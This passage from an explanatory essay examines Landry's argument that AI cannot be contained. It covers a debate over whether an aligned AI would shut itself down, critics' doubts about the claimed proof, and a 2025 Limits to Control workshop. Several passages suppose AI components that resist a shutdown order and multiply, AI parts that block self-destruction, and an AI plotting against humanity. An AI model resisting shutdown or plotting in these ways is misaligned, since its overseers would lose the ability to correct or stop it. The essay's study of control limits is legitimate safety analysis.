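The conclusion affects what Ellen thinks of present research. Shulman argued that examining the inside of an AI could expose a plot against humanity, which would help prevent the attack and persuade sceptics. Ellen replied that finding some dangers would not make the machinery safe in the long term, and that developers would use the apparent progress to justify building more powerful systems. Shulman compared this to seeing no value in stopping a nuclear attack because the enemy might later kill you another way. Even if extinction were certain eventually, preventing an earlier one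 would save everyone who lived in between. Ellen's worry about developers could be correct whether or not the convergence argument is.

### Whether an aligned AI would shut itself down

If extinction were certain, an AI that cared about people could presumably work this out and switch itself off, like a villager bitten by a werewolf who kills himself before the full moon. Landry objected that this assumes without proof that the AI would be aligned and stay aligned long enough to act. He also thought that an AI that found alignment impossible would probably keep running and pursue some other goal.

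The person who had told the story replied that Petillo's argument starts with an aligned AI, so a critic may start there too. Petillo agreed. The nine steps assume initial alignment because an AI without it would probably kill everyone for more familiar reasons. Ellen tried to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that they meant different things by alignment. An AI may act consistently on the goals its makers specified even if some of its components don't act in ways that protect people everywhere. Landry doubts only that all the components can be made to protect people in this way. But to shut itself down, the AI would only need to value human survival and act on that once, which doesn't require such complete alignment.

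Petillo thought timing would matter more. An AI that had just finished training in a laboratory might only have to convince its operators that building it was a bad idea. An AI already running factories around the world might make things worse by shutting down, because the components hardest to switch off would be the ones left. If it had a billion components and its shutdown order failed to stop one in a million, 1,000 would survive, and nearly all of them would have some trait that helped them resist the order. If the survivors doubled every month, there would be a billion again after 20 months. However, most components could not multiply without mines, factories and power stations, so a shutdown that stopped those would probably end the process.

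The AI could also take a less drastic step, such as refusing to automate certain jobs, so that it always needed people, or installing a device that shut it down whenever people came to harm. Either step would restore some of the protection people get from the AI's dependence on them. The machinery would have to stop variants from working around that limit, and people would have to prevent anyone else from building machinery without it. Another critic suggested that an AI could help people for 20 years and then destroy itself. Landry replied that some of the AI's parts might prevent this, and that there might be more than one AI. Both are real dangers, but neither makes failure certain.

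### The state of the proof

Landry says he has put his reasoning into a formal system. According to *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, the description of a project led by Ellen, he used computer programs and a precise analytical language that other researchers cannot readily follow. The description acknowledges that nobody had proved uncontainability in mathematical notation from empirically sound premises. The project tried to do so with two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on long-term risks.

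Sandberg's contribution to the description is more cautious than Landry's conclusion. He presents it as a "thesis" that no control mechanism can guarantee aligned behaviour, and proposes analysing it with the toy model of hashiness. After proving uncontainability, the team would try to prove that feedback from outside is strong enough to produce a lethal outcome. This feedback spreads code whose physical effects help to maintain that code.

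Landry's writing has put many readers off. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, read one of his essays after following links for the claim that AI safety is impossible. Christiano said he had read it only lightly and did not intend to study the work closely. He concluded that the scientific community would probably regard it as "crankery". He found the essay's references to theorems by Gödel and others "at best an allegory", with no mathematics connecting them to the conclusion. He also said that the long-term effects of any decision, including having a child, are hard to analyse, and that the essay did not explain why building an AI was different. Ellen answered that a child, unlike the machinery, stops growing and needs the same surroundings as other people.

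Ellen thought that Christiano was applying a double standard, because he had written that it felt as though it should be possible to avoid serious misalignment, and the field had accepted this without demanding a proof. She added that somebody reading only an outline of Gödel's work might have dismissed him too. But Gödel published a proof that other logicians could check line by line. Christiano also presented his remark as a hunch, whereas Landry had claimed certainty.

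A later critic skimmed a 134-page version of Landry's *An Immanent Metaphysics*, the 517-page book on which his terms depend, and could make no sense of it. The critic found about 50 pages of Landry's other articles reasonably coherent, though oddly worded and far too confident. Ellen replied that Landry uses his terms in roughly their everyday senses, but that the philosophy underneath them is very complicated, and that Jim Rutt, who is usually suspicious of metaphysics, had read the book and thought well enough of it to interview Landry. Ellen also denied ever having claimed that a mathematical proof exists, explaining that Landry had reasoned in his own formal notation and that they now avoided the word "proof" because readers took it to mean a mathematical one. Ellen said the comparisons with Gödel and Galois were meant only to help readers who knew those theories.

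Ellen has also cited Sandberg's involvement as evidence that Landry is not a crank. It is some evidence that the argument deserves attention, and the critic agreed that a paper written with Sandberg would probably be sound. But the critic expected the paper to prove something like Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem, with premises too strong for us to learn much about real AI from the result. Sandberg examined the part of the argument about limits to control, so his interest is only weak evidence that selection must lead to extinction.

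How Ellen and Landry want people to approach the work makes it harder to check. Conveying the model to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation. The project asked its volunteers not to look for flaws until they understood the model, and Ellen has said that discussions usually fail unless the other person puts in at least a fifth as much time as Ellen does. Unfamiliar ideas often need patience, but if a reader rejects the argument early, this rule gives no way to tell whether the reader has misunderstood it or found a real mistake. With a theorem that stated its premises, people could check the mathematics without first accepting Landry's philosophy, and could argue separately about whether the premises are true.

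In 2025 a group of researchers tried to make the subject its own field. Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* announced a three-day meeting at the University of Louisville from 11 to 13 June, with Yampolskiy, Sandberg and Landry among the participants. Its organisers described the idea that people can keep enough control over AI as a hypothesis needing serious investigation. Sandberg planned a talk on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" Thibaud Veron was to present toy models of control, and Petillo was to hold a session on explaining the subject better.

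A commenter on the announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop*, thought a central question was whether an AI could be made to want people to control it. Someone replied that this might come up in discussion but was not on the agenda, which focused on the environment an AI evolves in, and that they would not feel safe if control depended on the AI's cooperation. That worry is sensible, but the convergence argument is supposed to hold even when the AI cooperates fully.

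The organisers listed two forthcoming papers, one by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Veron on limits to control, and one by Richard Everheart on a logical framework for alignment. In November 2026 the announcement still included no title for either paper, and its results section listed only what the workshop might produce.
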